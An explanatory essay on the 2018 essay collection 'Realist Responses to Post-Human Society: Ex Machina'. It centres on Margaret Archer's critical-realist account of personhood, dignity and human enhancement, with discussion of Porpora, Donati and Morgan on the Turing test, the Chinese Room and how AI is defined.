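# Margaret Archer and "Realist Responses to Post-Human Society: Ex Machina" (2018)

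## What is the book, and what dispute does it enter?

*Realist Responses to Post-Human Society*, subtitled *Ex Machina*, is a collection of essays in social theory about what distinguishes human beings, what they are worth, and how technologies that alter bodies or imitate minds bear on both questions. Its editors are Ismael Al-Amoudi, who works in organisation studies, and Jamie Morgan, an economic sociologist. The contributors all belonged to the Centre for Social Ontology, a research group that the British sociologist Margaret Archer (1943–2023) founded in Lausanne in the early 2010s. (Social ontology is the study of what sorts of things exist in society.) Routledge published the book in the summer of 2018 with a copyright date of 2019, so citations of the same edition may give either year.

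Archer wrote the second chapter, on why being a person does not require a human body. She did not edit the book, but she is easily mistaken for its editor because she and Andrea Maccarini, who wrote chapter 6, edited a later volume in the same series.

*Realist Responses* is the first volume in Routledge's series *The Future of the Human*. The publisher announced a trilogy, but the plan had grown to four volumes by the time of Archer and Morgan's (2020) interview, *Contributions to realist social theory*. The second volume, Al-Amoudi and Lazega's *Post-Human Institutions and Organizations*, covers how smart machines affect firms, hospitals, armies and households. The third, Carrigan and Porpora's *Post-Human Futures*, considers where artificial intelligence and enhancement may lead. The fourth, Archer and Maccarini's *What is Essential to Being Human?* (2021), contains an exchange between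 Archer and Douglas Porpora about robots. Archer has a chapter in every volume.

The same group had just finished five books on whether modern societies had become "morphogenic", meaning that the processes that transform social arrangements now outweigh those that preserve them. They stopped short of announcing a new kind of society, but one of the propositions they drew up was that the new is not automatically good. They carried that caution over to human enhancement, the changing of human bodies or capacities by technical means.

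Al-Amoudi and Morgan begin their introduction with the film that gave the book its subtitle. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a human being or a machine. In *Ex Machina*, a young programmer can see that he is dealing with a robot, and he must say whether he sincerely believes it is a person. The ending leaves open whether the robot was a calculating machine with a great gift for imitation or a person damaged by captivity. Someone who thinks that only human beings can be persons would reject the second reading, and the contributors disagree about that view, among other things.

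### Critical realism and emergence

The contributors share a background in critical realism, a philosophy of social science that Roy Bhaskar began in the 1970s. It holds that social structures and persons are real and have causal powers of their own. For example, a landlord's power to evict affects how a tenant behaves even in years when the landlord never uses it, and it would do so whether or not a sociologist had a theory about it.

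Bhaskar reached this position by reasoning from laboratory experiments. As Rutzou explains in *Critical Realism*, scientists set up experiments because outside them many mechanisms operate at once, and one event rarely follows another with perfect regularity. Yet scientists expect the mechanism they isolate to keep operating outside the laboratory. A causal law must therefore concern the powers of things rather than regular sequences of events, which rarely occur there. Bhaskar then applied this argument to society. As *What is “critical” about critical realism?* (2013) puts it, social entities have real causal powers, and sociology can discover the details.

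Critical realists do not all hold a single set of doctrines. The Critical Realism Network's *What is Critical Realism?* (2017) compares them to a family whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, and describes their position as a stance on science that by itself "explains nothing". Two critical realists can agree that persons have real powers and still disagree about what a person is.

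Emergence is the central idea in Archer's writing. An emergent property is a property or power that a whole has because of how its parts are related, and that the parts lack on their own. Water puts out fires, although hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds the flames. Archer's own example was education. She told Morgan that in the mid-1960s England and France had the same educational components: schools, universities, teachers, students and texts. In France, most change had to pass through national politics, and it came in stops and starts, with outbursts of direct action in between. Teachers in England could start changes themselves, and the system shifted by small steps. Archer traced the difference to how each country had organised the parts. She pointed out that school systems and people each have properties the other lacks, such as a system's centralisation and a person's ability to reflect.

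### Archer on structure, agency and the self

That contrast between systems and people occupied her for most of her career. Sociologists call it the problem of structure and agency, the problem of how a society's lasting arrangements relate to what its members do. In *Margaret S. Archer (1943-2023)* (2023), a tribute for the International Sociological Association, Frédéric Vandenberghe and Sari Hanafi describe her theory as connecting structure, culture and agency without "conflation". This was her word for treating people as mere products of society, society as the mere sum of what people do, or the two as too entangled for anyone to study how one affects the other.

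Archer's remedy was to consider structure and action over time. People inherit a structure, act within it, and leave it changed or unchanged for those who come next. The philosopher Peter Manicas asked why we should suppose that structures do anything at all if they have effects only through people. Archer replied that the wires bringing electricity into her house do not make the national grid irrelevant to her lights. The comparison holds only if the structure existed before the people who now act within it, which her emphasis on sequence was meant to establish.

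By the 1990s Archer had come to think that critical realists had a weaker account of people than of structures. In *Being Human* (2000), she set out to supply a better one and criticized two pictures of the person that she found too thin. "Modernity's Man" is the rational bargain-hunter of economic theory, whose preferences are already fixed. "Society's Being" is the person of social constructionism, the view that selves are products of social life and above all of language. Archer argued that both pictures leave out something they need, a continuous sense of being the same self over time. The bargain-hunter has to know that the preferences he is pursuing are his, and someone whose social obligations clash has to know that she is the one who must deal with them.

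Archer argued that this sense of self comes from bodily practice, before language. A child first learns to tell itself from what is not itself, then a subject from an object, and only afterwards itself from other people. An infant begins to learn the first distinction when it bites a blanket and then its own hand. Archer drew on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that embodied memory gives people their sense of continuity, and on neurobiological evidence that recognition and physical skills last without depending on language. She also concluded from Jean Piaget's experiments that children acquire basic principles of logic by handling things. Chernilo (2017), in *Reflexivity*, a study of her thought, sets out the argument behind that last point. Nobody could teach a child through conversation that a thing is itself and not something else, because the child must already grasp this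 to follow a conversation.

Archer anticipated the objection that, even if this is true of infants, language takes over later. She answered that adults never stop dealing with nature and with objects, so practice remains part of their lives. That seems right, but it does more to show that language is not the whole of an adult self than to show how large a share language has. Her position was also motivated by a moral worry, which Chernilo quotes, that if a human being becomes a person only by acquiring social skills, it is unclear what others owe to people who never learn to speak or who lose their speech.

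In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), Archer wrote that the human body "defines who can be persons". Her 2018 chapter is therefore surprising, because it claims that a person need not have a human body.

### Three orders of reality, and what people care about

*Being Human* also contains Archer's scheme for explaining why people care about different things. She argued that everyone lives in three orders of reality at once, and that each brings a concern nobody can simply ignore. In the natural order, which includes weather, food, injury and illness, the concern is physical well-being. In the practical order of tools and other made things, it is competent performance. In the social order of dealings with other people, it is self-worth.

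Archer treated emotions as commentaries on how a person is faring in the natural, practical and social orders, and she stressed that these commentaries do not fit neatly together. A mountain guide on an exposed ridge, for example, is cold and afraid (natural), has a rope to handle properly (practical), and has clients relying on her (social). If the guide obeys her fear, she may climb badly and let her clients down, but if she ignores it, she may get someone killed. So people have to rank their concerns and find a way of living that leaves some room for all of them. In Archer's phrase, "we are who we are because of what we care about", since each person's identity comes from which concerns he or she puts first and how the rest fit around them.

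A concern in this sense is whatever matters to a subject enough to direct its actions. A father who turns down a better-paid night shift because he wants to be home when his children wake is acting on a concern. A passing wish that changes nothing he does would not count. Archer argued in *Making our Way through the World* (2007) that no one can have an ultimate concern and fail to do something about it.

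Reflexivity, people's ability to consider themselves in relation to their circumstances, comes between having a concern and acting on it. Archer held that people exercise it through inner conversation, which is mostly silent. Someone assembling a flat-pack wardrobe who wonders what comes next and looks at the leaflet is only weakly reflexive, because the answer is in the leaflet. Someone who lies awake asking whether to take a job in another city, given an ailing mother and a dislike of her present work, is fully reflexive, because she is asking a question that is partly about herself. For Archer, reflexivity also distinguished human powers from those of most other things. Logs float and stones sink automatically, whereas a person who can lift a stone can decide not to.

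Her later work with the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, another contributor to the 2018 book, added the idea of relational goods, such as trust, which exist only in a relationship and cannot be divided between the people in it. For example, two neighbours who keep each other's spare keys share a trust that neither can take with her if she moves away. The idea matters for enhancement because a technology that improves each individual could still damage the relational goods they share.

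### Transhumanism, posthumanism and the editors' worry

Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should take human beings beyond their present biological limits. Posthumanism is a family of theories that deny humans a special or central place among animals, machines and things. Despite their similar names, the two take opposing views of humanism. Carrigan and Porpora (2021), in *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti’s Posthumanism*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who traces transhumanism to secular humanism and wants to add medicine and technology to older means of improving people, such as education. On this view, humanism did not go far enough, whereas posthumanists think it went wrong from the start by setting human beings above everything else. Some posthumanists, known as actor-network theorists, also count non-human things as actors, so a speed bump and a police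 officer can both help explain why a driver slowed down.

Al-Amoudi and Morgan use "transhumanism" a little differently, to mean the long history of enhancement, including fitness training, spectacles and walking sticks. By that definition almost everyone is a transhumanist in practice, and it would be silly to oppose transhumanism wholesale. They think the pace may be new, now that enhancement includes bio-engineering, chips inside the body and brain-controlled mechanical limbs. They distinguish transhumanism from antihumanism, an older philosophical tradition that questions or rejects the category of the human. The book also uses "antihumanist" for practices and institutions that treat people accordingly.

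The editors think the danger lies in the combination. Suppose a company offers its staff an implant that improves concentration. This invented case raises questions that the editors list: Is it fair to those who refuse? Does it respect the dignity of those who accept? What is the extra concentration for? Anyone who asks such questions relies on some idea of what human beings are and what is good for them. In the editors' view, posthumanist theory weakens that idea just when people need it and leaves them with "shifting ontological and ethical compasses". An employer that already manages its staff as a resource will have every reason to adopt the implant without waiting for an answer. The editors also ask why decent people take part in dehumanising practices or put up with them, a question they think calls for social science as well as philosophy. Without research on it, they say, discussion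 will not get beyond fantasy or the truism that such developments are sometimes good and sometimes bad.

Carrigan and Porpora report a serious posthumanist reply, that the "human" of humanism was white, imperialist and masculine, so the standard the editors want to protect has itself served to exclude people. Archer had answered a version of this argument in *Being Human*. She wrote there that resistance to exclusion requires a self that "has been violated, knows it and can do something about it", and that if humanity is only a gift from society, society can withhold it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to condemn injustice while treating the self as wholly a social product. It is weaker against a posthumanist who accepts that selves are real and asks why only human ones should count. In her chapter, Archer concedes more to this second critic than might be expected, because she defends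 the person, whatever the person's body is like.

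## What does Archer say makes someone a person?

Archer later condensed the argument of her chapter, "Bodies, Persons and Human Enhancement: Why These Distinctions Matter" (pp. 10–32), into four propositions in *Friendship Between Human Beings and AI Robots?* (2021). She wrote there that a person needs a body, a first-person perspective (the capacity to think of oneself as oneself), reflexivity and concerns. Without concerns, the first-person perspective and reflexivity would not lead to action. She concluded that the body need not, in principle, be human, and that human enhancement is compatible with being a person.

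### A body, but not necessarily a human one

The requirement of a body goes back to *Being Human*, where Archer argued that children gain a sense of self by handling things. In her interview with Morgan, she said that selfhood requires a body. Ábrahám (2025) compares Archer with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *Personhood in the digital realm* and explains that, for Archer, personhood emerges from selfhood through reflexivity and concerns.

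On this reasoning, the body matters because it lets a subject act on the world and meet resistance, which a body not made of living tissue can also do. The editors' introduction to *Realist Responses to Post-Human Society* says that she considers biological embodiment neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. This is consistent with her own summary, because the editors mean a biological body and she means a body of any kind. She had not separated the two in 1995, when she wrote that the human body defines who can be a person.

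In *What is a person?*, Donati (2024) objects that the body is a constitutive part of a person, not an accessory. He argues that a subject with a wholly artificial body would be a cyborg and not a human person. Archer could agree, since she never said it would be a human person.

Donati's other evidence, which is harder to answer, comes from interviews that Ferrito and colleagues held with men who had committed homicide. The men rebuilt their identities by reflecting on what they had done, as Archer would expect, but they did so through their own bodies and through other people, for instance by feeling the pain of the victim's wife and children. Donati concludes that Archer made reflexivity too much a matter of the mind. The interviews are good evidence about how human beings reflect, but they don't show whether a different body could support a different sort of reflection. Archer expected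 bodies to make a difference. People can be terrified of falling into Arctic water, she wrote, but they cannot fear that they will rust, which would be a real danger to a metal body. The kind of body a subject has affects what it has reason to care about, but Archer denied that it determines whether the subject can care at all.

### Baker's first-person perspective, and what Archer added

Archer took the idea of a first-person perspective from the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. A hungry cat may go to its bowl without ever thinking that it is the one who is hungry. A woman who wonders whether she is too old to retrain as a nurse, however, is thinking of herself as herself.

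Metapsychology's review of Baker's book *Persons and Bodies* (2000) places her between two older positions. Immaterialists hold that a person is fundamentally a soul or mind, and so is not identical with a body, while animalists hold that a person is an organism, and so is. Baker agreed with the animalists that human persons are material and with the immaterialists that they are not identical with their bodies. She held that the body "constitutes" the person. Philosophers often explain this relation with a marble statue. Smashing the statue destroys it but not the marble, so the two cannot be the same thing, even though the statue contained nothing but marble. For Baker, a person goes on existing for as long as the first-person perspective does, whether or not the same body does.

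Archer accepted that being a person depends on this inner perspective and not on the kind of body. But she told Morgan that her own condition, reflexivity, was more demanding, because it involves considering oneself in a social setting and asking what to do there. Someone in a long queue, for example, can be aware that she is the one waiting without asking herself whether the wait is worth it. Donati describes Archer as embracing Baker's theory, which is fair on the question of bodies but leaves out how much she thought the theory lacked.

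To explain how a subject can ask itself such a question, Archer went back to a nineteenth-century dispute between Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill over whether introspection requires the mind to split into an observer and something observed. Mill proposed that a person first has a thought and then, after a short interval, inspects it from memory. Archer kept the interval but replaced inspection with conversation, in which a person asks herself something and then answers, speaking and listening by turns. Archer took from William James the idea that people review the words of an answer as they form it, keeping those that fit and rejecting others. Suppose a man tells himself that he is changing jobs for the money, notices that this is not quite true, and tries again. He has made himself the object of his own thought without splitting his mind.

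It is less clear whether reflexivity and concerns make a subject a person or only a particular person. In her 2021 summary, Archer wrote that the first-person perspective needs them "in order to define personal and social identities". Donati explains personal identity as who I am for myself, and social identity as who I am for others. Archer's wording could mean that a being with only the first-person perspective is already a person, but has not yet formed an identity. The chapter itself was stricter. Ábrahám quotes its description of reflexivity and concerns as "dual conditions for personhood", and the editors also understood Archer to require both. The stricter version makes it hard to count newborn babies and some patients as persons.

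### Why a person needs concerns

Archer told Morgan that people in much the same circumstances do different things, and that the explanation has to include what matters to them. Suppose a factory closes and the owners offer every worker a job in another city. One welder accepts and another refuses because he looks after his brother. Both know their situation and have thought about it, so neither awareness nor reflexivity explains the difference. Archer said that concerns give reflexivity "traction", meaning that they give a person something to reflect on when deciding what to do.

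Archer was arguing partly with other sociologists. Donati describes a two-step form of explanation that she rejected, in which society shapes a situation and the theorist then supplies people's motives, such as objective interests, rational calculation or ingrained habit. Archer replaced these motives with people's own concerns and deliberations. She also pointed out that something constrains people only if it hinders what they want to do. The price of a train ticket, for example, does not constrain someone who has no wish to travel.

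Archer concluded that emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for caring. People check the warranty when they buy an appliance and keep spare light bulbs, generally without feeling anything. A photograph of a dead child on an Aegean beach moved many people to tears, but most of them did nothing for asylum seekers. Archer did think that emotion can help people remain faithful to what they care about.

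The photograph example shows that feeling is not enough. The light bulb example is weaker evidence, since someone may buy bulbs calmly but only because he would hate to be left in the dark. Porpora's *On robophilia and robophobia* also questions the minor role Archer gives emotions. If he is right, a person must be able to feel as well as think and act, and fewer beings could qualify than Archer supposed.

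### Pacemakers, implants and the word "hybrid"

A man with a pacemaker still meets Archer's conditions, because he still thinks of himself as himself and still worries about his daughter's exams. Baker's *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis* also suggests why the device raises no difficulty. Baker rejected the idea that a self could be a temporary combination of an organism and some outside resource, and argued for lasting subjects with integrated bodies. A pacemaker is plausibly part of such a body, unlike a phone that its owner picks up and puts down.

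Archer saw pacemakers as part of a long history of human enhancement. She dated it at least to pastoralism, the herding of animals, which improved nutrition and made people taller and stronger. She therefore saw little use in the word "hybrid" for describing how present-day humans relate to advanced machines. If technical improvement makes someone a hybrid, then humans have been hybrids throughout recorded history, and the word does not distinguish some people from others. She also told Morgan that transplants and genetic modification were already moving the definition of "being human" away from nature, without needing a transhumanist movement "to give it a shove".

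This use of "enhancement" is much broader than usual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*, the ethical debate is overwhelmingly about techniques that biologically change bodies and brains, such as surgery, drugs and genetic alteration. Supporters of these techniques often stress their continuity with familiar ones. *Human Enhancement Ethics* gives the example of asking how taking modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, differs from drinking a good cup of tea.

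Archer used the continuity to show that an altered body can still be the body of a person. It is good evidence for that, since nobody thinks that a better diet or a pacemaker makes someone less of a person. It is poor evidence that every enhancement is desirable, but she did not use it that way. According to the editors, she judged an enhancement good if it serves inclusive concerns, for example by prolonging a meaningful life, and bad if it serves individualistic or competitive ones, because these eventually damage the relations on which persons depend. By that standard, a drug that keeps people alert could be good when a rescue team takes it and bad in an office where everyone takes it to outlast everyone else.

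Donati complains that Archer neglected technologies that merge with the person, such as brain implants and deep brain stimulation, which treats the brain with electrical pulses. Suppose an implant stops a man's tremor but leaves him indifferent to the family he used to live for. Baker would count him as the same person as long as his first-person perspective lasts. He also meets Archer's conditions for being a person if he still deliberates and cares about something. But Archer, borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, also held that what people care about makes them who they are, so his family could reasonably say that he is no longer the man they knew. Archer's conditions are more useful for deciding whether he is a person than for deciding whether he is still the same person.

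### The non-organic friend and the patient on life support

Archer would call a being of metal and silicon a person if it thought of itself as itself, considered what to do in its circumstances, and cared about some things enough to act on them. Her argument does not show that any such being exists, but it removes one reason for denying it personhood, that it has the wrong sort of body.

According to Ábrahám, Archer thought that people could become friends with someone whose body is not organic, but not with an unknown patient on life support (p. 27 of the chapter). By friendship she meant a relationship that produces trust, reciprocity and a shared orientation towards the ends of joint action. An unresponsive patient cannot return trust or join in doing anything. She called the patient "anonymous", so the comparison leaves out his old friends, who have a past with him.

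Even if the patient cannot make friends, it does not follow that he is not a person. A stranger under anaesthetic cannot make friends either, yet everyone still regards him as a person. Personhood must therefore depend on the capacity for reflexivity, not on its use at a given moment. Archer's research on inner conversation fits this reading. She used the term "fractured reflexives" for people whose inner conversations only deepen their distress and lead to no purposeful action. She still described them as reflexive in their own way. The patient's failure to respond also does not prove that he lacks a perspective, because bystanders can observe only his responses.

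But some patients have permanently lost the capacity. They do not meet Archer's conditions, and if Baker is right, the person has ceased to exist although the body is alive. Frankfurt was willing to accept this kind of consequence. Ábrahám quotes him as saying that members of other species could conceivably be persons and that some members of our own might not be.

### Dignity and the humans who fall short

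When Archer defined reflexivity, she called it an ability "shared by all normal people", which leaves out newborn babies, people with very advanced dementia and the permanently unconscious. Her earlier account of the self had covered people who never learn to speak, because it began with practice rather than language. By making reflexivity and concerns conditions of personhood, she reopened the question of what others owe to human beings who have a self but cannot deliberate.

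According to Ábrahám, Archer held on page 23 of the chapter that dignity is relational, something other people "confer", and not a feature of personhood. She was disagreeing with Christian Smith, a fellow critical realist, who wrote that personhood is the hallmark of the human being and that dignity cannot be removed from personhood. Archer told Morgan that Smith's view entailed speciesism, which means favouring some beings over others because of their species.

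One advantage of Archer's view is that the patient on life support can keep his dignity after he has ceased to be a person, because dignity does not come from being one. Nurses confer dignity when they call him by his name and draw the curtain before they wash him, and they can do this without first settling whether he is still a person.

But people who can confer dignity can also refuse it. Archer herself noted in her 2021 paper that people in antiquity regarded the enslaved as non-human and justified their subordination by saying that they had no souls. She could reply that the enslaved plainly had a first-person perspective, reflexivity and concerns, so those who denied them dignity were wrong about the facts. This reply works for the enslaved, but not for the patient, who really has lost those capacities. In *Being Human*, Archer objected to treating humanity as society's gift, and her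 objection applies just as well to treating dignity as a gift from other people.

Archer had earlier based human worth on religion. She was president of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences from 2014 to 2019, and Ábrahám reports that in a 2011 article on Catholic social thought she held that we should treat every human being as having worth and dignity because God made them in his image. This protects the patient, since no neighbour or doctor can take away what God has given. But Ábrahám adds that she actually wrote that every *person* is made in the image of God, and the wording matters once being human is distinguished from being a person. If every human being has the image, then the patient is protected by belonging to the species, which is close to what she rejected in Smith. If only persons have it, it may not cover the patient, and it would cover a person made of metal.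 Either way, it gives people who do not believe in God no reason to protect him.

The German philosopher Robert Spaemann took a contrary view in his 1996 article "Is Every Human Being a Person?" Ábrahám writes that, for Spaemann, belonging to the human species is both necessary and sufficient for being a person. Newborns and unconscious patients are therefore persons without having to demonstrate any capacity, and their standing doesn't depend on others granting it. But on this view a being of another kind could never be a person, however well it reasoned and however much it cared about others, and Archer wanted to end that exclusion.

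Someone could keep half of Spaemann's rule, that every human being is a person, and add that some other beings might be persons too. This would protect the patient and allow the non-organic friend to count as a person. Archer would probably have objected that it counts human beings as persons because of their species and other beings because of their abilities. A smaller change would be to keep her four propositions as an account of what a person is, but deny that persons are the only beings we must protect. Archer's account allows this because she already separates dignity from personhood. She would still need to explain why people ought to confer dignity on the patient, since being able to confer it is not a reason to do so.

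## How did the other contributors answer transhumanism and posthumanism?

The American sociologist Douglas Porpora agreed with Archer that a person need not be human. In *Vulcans, Klingons, and humans*, Porpora (2019) makes the case using *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans prize logic and whose Klingons prize honour in battle. He argues that if such beings exist, humanism has to cover them, because it must mean more than concern for *Homo sapiens*. He also argues that if an artificial intelligence became self-conscious, it should have "the same sanctity and rights" as a self-conscious organism.

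Porpora asks for humane treatment of anything sentient, and especially of anything self-conscious. He also writes of "thou-ness", which roughly means being someone others can address as "you" rather than treat as an "it". He finds a thou wherever there is empathy, love and sacrifice. A thou that can also communicate with linguistic understanding is a person with rights. A dog that pines for its owner may therefore be a thou, though it cannot hold a conversation. This is a good reply to posthumanists who accuse humanists of favouring their own species, but it does not answer someone who asks why self-consciousness should count for more than, say, the life of a forest.

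Porpora disagrees with Archer about where persons come from. He calls them "a social emergent", something that communities produce, and cites the sociologists Émile Durkheim and George Herbert Mead. Mead held that a child acquires a self by learning to see itself as others see it. Archer had argued in *Being Human* that a sense of self comes first from handling things. On Porpora's view, a robot would presumably need a community willing to accept it before it could become a person.

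### Donati on going beyond the human

Pierpaolo Donati also starts from relationships, but he ends up much less welcoming to machines. He writes about transcendence, or how human beings go beyond what they are. According to Ábrahám, Donati considers two existing accounts before giving his own. One locates transcendence wholly in technological evolution, and the other in an "immanent process of creation", a process within the world that produces something new. Ábrahám likens these to two familiar forecasts, that humans will become immortal or that machines will develop a will of their own and enslave us.

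Donati describes transcendence as a relation that emerges between what exists and what could exist. He argues that people go beyond themselves mainly through their relationships with one another, rather than by becoming enhanced individuals. Suppose two brothers who have not spoken for years make peace and start looking after their father together. Neither has become stronger or cleverer, but together they can now do something that neither could do before.

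Donati does not oppose every attempt to overcome human weakness. In *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix*, Donati (2019) distinguishes overcoming weakness from altering selected human qualities until the result is a being "other than human". By that distinction, a drug that restores an old woman's memory differs from a programme to breed people who never forget.

Donati also claims that no natural, artificial or hybrid entity could replace the relational nature of human beings. The example of the brothers does not support so strong a claim. It shows that improving individuals can miss much of what matters to them, but it does not show which kinds of being can take part in a relationship. Archer developed the idea of relational goods with Donati and still thought that people could be friends with someone whose body was not organic. To exclude machines, Donati needs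 a further premise, such as his view that the human body is a constitutive part of the person.

### Morgan on two ways of defining AI

Jamie Morgan's chapter, *Yesterday's tomorrow today* (2018), fills more than a quarter of the book. Morgan focuses more on how researchers came to define artificial intelligence, and what their definitions leave out, than on whether a machine could be a person.

He distinguishes AI defined by its function from AI considered as an entity. His example of the first is the definition in the 2016 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the study's first. The report adopts the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". It adds that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality,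 but not in kind. Considering AI as an entity means asking what directs the function, and whether the machine has purposes or is conscious.

Morgan calls these approaches weak and strong AI, terms he borrowed from the philosopher John Searle but uses more broadly. For Searle, weak AI meant using computers as tools for studying the mind, and strong AI was the claim that a sufficiently complex computer is a mind.

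Morgan objects that a single scale from calculators to brains has no thresholds at which something new emerges. He also thinks functional definitions result partly from how researchers look for them. For example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its objectives in different environments. Their definition left out good sense, judgement and awareness of why one's behaviour is relevant because only some of the 70 included them.

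An engineer could reply that a program's success at a task is easier to measure than its good sense. Morgan accepts that researchers have practical reasons to put off asking what an AI is, but he worries that the question will go unexamined while other people build, sell and regulate the technology.

### Turing's imitation game

Morgan traces the functional approach to Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a digital computer took the man's place.

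He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Morgan first asks whether Turing showed that a computer could play the imitation game. Turing's examples are mostly single replies. One player says his longest strands of hair are about nine inches, and another, asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, says he never could write poetry. A real conversation requires improvisation, and a player who kept dodging questions would arouse suspicion. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges were ready to excuse its mistakes.

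This objection is much weaker now than it was in 2018, because chatbots can hold long conversations on almost any subject. Morgan had allowed that programs might learn to talk naturally from huge collections of human conversation. His remark that engineers had to rebuild a neural network for each new kind of task is also out of date.

Morgan also asks whether the game is a proper substitute for the original question, and better chatbots do not settle that. Turing compared the digital computer with a "human computer", a person who calculates by following fixed rules. Morgan argues that readers can easily slide from accepting that a machine can do what this person does to accepting that the machine thinks, and then that the human mind is itself a computer. Turing admitted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but said that his question could be answered without solving the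 mystery. He was right if the question is whether a machine can imitate a person, but if it is whether the machine thinks, he still had to show that imitation is good evidence of thought.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's 1980 thought experiment was meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. A woman who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. She receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first by shape, and then a third, with rules for choosing which symbols to send back. She doesn't know that the first two batches are stories, that the third contains questions about them, or that she is sending out answers. If the rules are good enough, her answers are as good as a native speaker's.

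She also answers some questions in English. The two sets of answers look equally competent from outside, but she understands only the English ones. Searle concluded that a computer running a program is in the same position as she is when she answers in Chinese. It manipulates symbols according to their form, which simulates understanding without duplicating it.

More than 25 replies appeared alongside Searle's paper. Some critics said that the woman is only part of a system, which might understand Chinese as a whole even though she does not. Others suggested that a robot that could see and touch things might connect its symbols to the world. Searle answered that a larger system still only manipulates symbols unless someone shows that it grasps their meaning.

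Morgan finds Searle's argument plausible but thinks it proves less than people often suppose. It shows that a successful imitation is not enough to establish understanding, but it leaves open whether a machine could understand, which Searle himself regarded as an empirical question. Morgan also asks what evidence could ever satisfy Searle. No performance would be enough, and Searle seems to treat the fact that we built the machine as a reason to doubt that it understands. Some critics accuse him of believing in "magic in the meat". They can point out that an artificial heart really pumps blood rather than simulating pumping. The dispute is then about whether a different material could also produce understanding, as it can pumping, or whether understanding depends on the biology of the brain.

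Morgan doubts that a machine would think as we do, even if it could think. People reconstruct their memories each time they recall them, whereas a machine might have perfect recall. It might also rewrite its own code or experience the world from several places at once, which would make its first-person perspective very unlike ours. Morgan wonders where compassion would come from in a being that did not expect to decline and die. He leaves these questions open, and they are better reasons to think a machine's mind would be unfamiliar than to think it couldn't have one.

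### What functional definitions leave out

Morgan mainly objects that functional definitions push aside the question of what human beings are. If a mind is only a set of functions, it is hard to see what anyone would lose when a better device takes over those functions. He thinks this view supports transhumanism.

Transhumanists describe their aims in terms of freedom and welfare. The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, defended "the moral right for those who so wish" to use technology to extend their capacities. It also advocated the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. Many transhumanists prefer a "proactionary" principle to a precautionary one, and favour taking risks in order to overcome them. David Pearce, who co-founded the association, wants biotechnology to abolish suffering.

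Morgan replies that removing suffering from the world is different from removing people's capacity to suffer. If a bullied clerk takes a drug that stops him minding, his colleagues are still bullying him. This is a strong objection to changing the clerk instead of stopping the bullying, but a weak one to relieving pain that nobody inflicts. Morgan also concedes that realist critics seem to assume transhumanist changes would be irreversible. If people could undo them, the case for caution would be weaker.

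Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska, who defend the proactionary principle, propose a welfare state that would let people take calculated risks with their lives and offer them repair or compensation when things go wrong. Carrigan and Porpora reply that this supposedly radical politics closely resembles the centrist welfare reforms of the 1990s. The resemblance is a reason to doubt that the proposal is new, but not a reason to reject compensation.

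Morgan then turns to the society adopting AI. The Stanford panel wanted people to judge uses of AI by "the value they create for human lives", but it warned against hasty regulation and favoured standards developed with trade associations. Morgan argues that this would leave much of the decision to firms, whose success depends on profit. People would have some influence as consumers, but firms shape what consumers can choose. Workers would have to rely on employers realising that if every firm replaces its staff, nobody will have wages to buy what the firms produce.

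His last topic is delegating everyday tasks to machines, which he discusses using Donati and Archer's idea of relational goods. According to Donati and Archer, such goods require people who know one another, value the relationship for more than what it gets them, and reciprocate over time. These people must also share the good and reflect together on what they share. Suppose a man's phone automatically writes and sends his sister a birthday message. The message arrives on time, but it lacks part of its value because he did not think about her.

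Morgan thinks the same problem could arise when robots care for old people. But a robot that lifts a frail woman out of bed might give her daughter more time to sit and talk with her. Whether delegation damages a relational good therefore depends on what people do with the time it frees. Morgan notes that earlier labour-saving technologies often led to more work, which is a reason to doubt that the daughter would keep that time. He does not work out which uses of AI would preserve relational goods and which would destroy them.

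### Longer lives, digital firms and dehumanising work

The book's last three chapters, by Maccarini, Carrigan and Al-Amoudi, are more sociological. Andrea Maccarini's "Trans-Human (Life-)Time" concerns changed biographies and a "deep change" in personal reflexivity. The subject matters for Archer's theory because she held that people have to rank their concerns. Someone who expected to live for 300 years could put off choosing between music and medicine by doing one after the other. Carrigan and Porpora report that Maccarini, in his chapter in the third volume of the series, warns that enhancement could make remaining human merely one option, and that it could make inequality part of people's make-up, so that nobody could escape it.

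Mark Carrigan's chapter, "The Evisceration of the Human Under Digital Capitalism", moves the discussion from future bodies to present-day firms. Carrigan and Porpora cite it when they discuss companies' control over data produced on their platforms. For instance, when a woman records her runs on an app, the company gets a detailed record of her habits that it can use in ways she does not control.

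In a chapter on management, Al-Amoudi asks what it means to call work dehumanising. Carrigan (2019), in *What does it mean to talk about work as dehumanising*, explains that one meaning is the "oppression or denial of human flourishing". Al-Amoudi argues that people cannot be fully human in organisations that repress specifically human powers, such as moral reasoning and the capacity to act out of love and solidarity. A call-centre worker who must keep to her script when a caller starts crying has those powers but is not allowed to use them.

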